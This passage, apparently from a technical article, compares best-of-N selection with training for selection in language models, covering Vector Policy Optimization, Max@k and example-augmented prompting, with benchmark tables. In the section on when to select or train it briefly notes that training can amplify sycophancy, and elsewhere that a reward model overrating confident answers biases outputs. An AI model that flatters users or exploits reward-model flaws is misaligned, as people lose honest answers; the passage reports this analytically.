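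Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, included the selection step in training. Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing operation that gives no gradient, so they developed imitation and reinforcement learning methods that work around this. The trained models learned to mix their best guess with more varied answers. For Gemma 2B on the MATH benchmark, best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 rose from 60% to 67%. The verifier still failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems that had one, so a better verifier could have raised accuracy more than the new training did.

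A newer method in this family, Max@k, rewards each answer for its contribution to the best score in random subsets of its group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared Max@k, using subsets of four, with their own method on Qwen3 models and reported best-of-30 scores.

| Task | GRPO | Max@k | Vector Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| MuSiQue | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
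| EUREQA | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Mazes | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |

Training for selection clearly helped on MuSiQue and the mazes. It made almost no difference on EUREQA, where only Vector Policy Optimization improved on GRPO.

Vector Policy Optimization keeps the parts of a reward separate instead of adding them into one number. The model writes a set of three answers in one response, so each answer can depart from those before it. Training then draws random weightings of the reward's parts, finds the best answer in the set under each weighting, and averages:

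R(S) = average over w of max over y in S of (w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …)

Suppose the reward has two parts, and the model can write an all-rounder that scores 0.6 on both or specialists that score 1 on one part and 0 on the other. With equal weights, the all-rounder gets 0.6 and each specialist gets 0.5, so ordinary training would lead the model to write the all-rounder. If the weights are instead random and we select the best candidate for each weighting, three copies of the all-rounder average 0.6, a set with both specialists averages 0.75, and adding the all-rounder to that set raises the average to 0.76.

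Such a model also did better here on the original, fixed weighting, for less obvious reasons. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training drops a strategy as soon as it scores below the current favourite, while random weightings keep it in use long enough to improve. Scoring three answers per response doesn't explain the gain. With three times as many training samples, GRPO reached a best-of-3 score of 0.763 on MuSiQue, against 0.779 for the new method.

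Vector Policy Optimization does worse than GRPO when the system draws only one answer. In the temperature runs, it scored 0.663 and GRPO scored 0.735. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO was also better with one attempt but worse with many.

The UltraFeedback result is the most relevant to alignment, and there Vector Policy Optimization lost its advantage over GRPO. The reward's five parts, including honesty and helpfulness, rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.82 across the GRPO-trained model's answers. Under such a reward, few answers do especially well on one part but not the others. Best-of-50 scored 0.776 with Vector Policy Optimization and 0.779 with GRPO, so a developer with this kind of reward model has no reason to prefer Vector Policy Optimization, which is more complicated.

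Training for a large N is also hard in practice because a group of eight answers doesn't directly measure best-of-64 performance. *What Should Post-Training Optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) addresses this problem. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe its approach as extrapolating from small training budgets to large deployment budgets.

### Adding examples to the prompt

A developer who can't train the model can still change the distribution it samples from. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, start from the case where the reference model gives good answers so rarely that no selection rule can find one. For each query, their system does the following:

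1. It retrieves high-reward examples that resemble the query.
2. The reference model rewrites them in the format and style of the task.
3. The system puts the rewritten examples in the prompt and draws N answers.
4. The reward model selects among those answers as usual.

On safety and mathematics benchmarks with several reference models, this gave better results at a fixed N and needed a smaller N to reach a given result. The potential gain is large when the main problem is that the candidates rarely include a good answer. If the examples raised the rate of good answers from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one among 16 candidates would rise from 1.6% to 56%.

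The examples also let the reward model influence the answers twice. If it overrates confident answers, the retrieved examples will be confident, the candidates will imitate them, and selection will favour the most confident candidate. Selection can still make an output at most N times as likely, but that limit is now relative to the model with the examples in its prompt, so a developer has to measure rare harms again with that prompt.

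The scores can also guide sampling while it is under way. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2026) filters answers by reward in sequence, without updating the model. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) gives a reason why showing a model its earlier answers with their scores might help. It proves that a language model's attention mechanism can combine scored examples much as a basic reinforcement learning update does. The proof sets the attention weights by hand, so it shows only that such a mechanism is possible, and real models may work differently.

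### When to select, train or do both

Selection is the better choice when the developer cannot access the weights, when traffic is well below the break-even, or when the reward model is likely to change soon. It also suits tasks like the mazes, where the reference model already produces occasional excellent answers and a reliable check can find them. The developer can tell whether a task fits this description from the stored pools of a trait audit.

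Selection can also test a reward model before training, using less compute than training would. If people don't prefer best-of-16 answers to ordinary ones, training on the same reward model is unlikely to be worth 2 million generations. If they do prefer them, that is weaker evidence that training will help, because training can amplify behaviours that selection reduces, as Anthropic found with sycophancy.

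Training is better when traffic is heavy, when users can't wait for a whole pool of candidates to finish, or when the model will act where no scorer can check it first. It is almost unavoidable when nearly every candidate fails, as with the tool calls. If candidates fail because their approaches are too similar, the training data should contain varied approaches, since more top-scoring candidates from the same pool will add little.

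Combining training with selection at inference makes sense when a better answer justifies generating several candidates. After GRPO on UltraFeedback, selecting from five candidates gave more than half the gain of selecting from 50. The safest combination trains on one reward model and selects with an exact check or a scorer built from different data, so that selection does not favour the same mistakes that training made more common. If the task has an exact check and a reward with conflicting parts, it is worth trying to train the model specifically for best-of-N selection, provided that the deployed system will always generate several candidates and choose among them.
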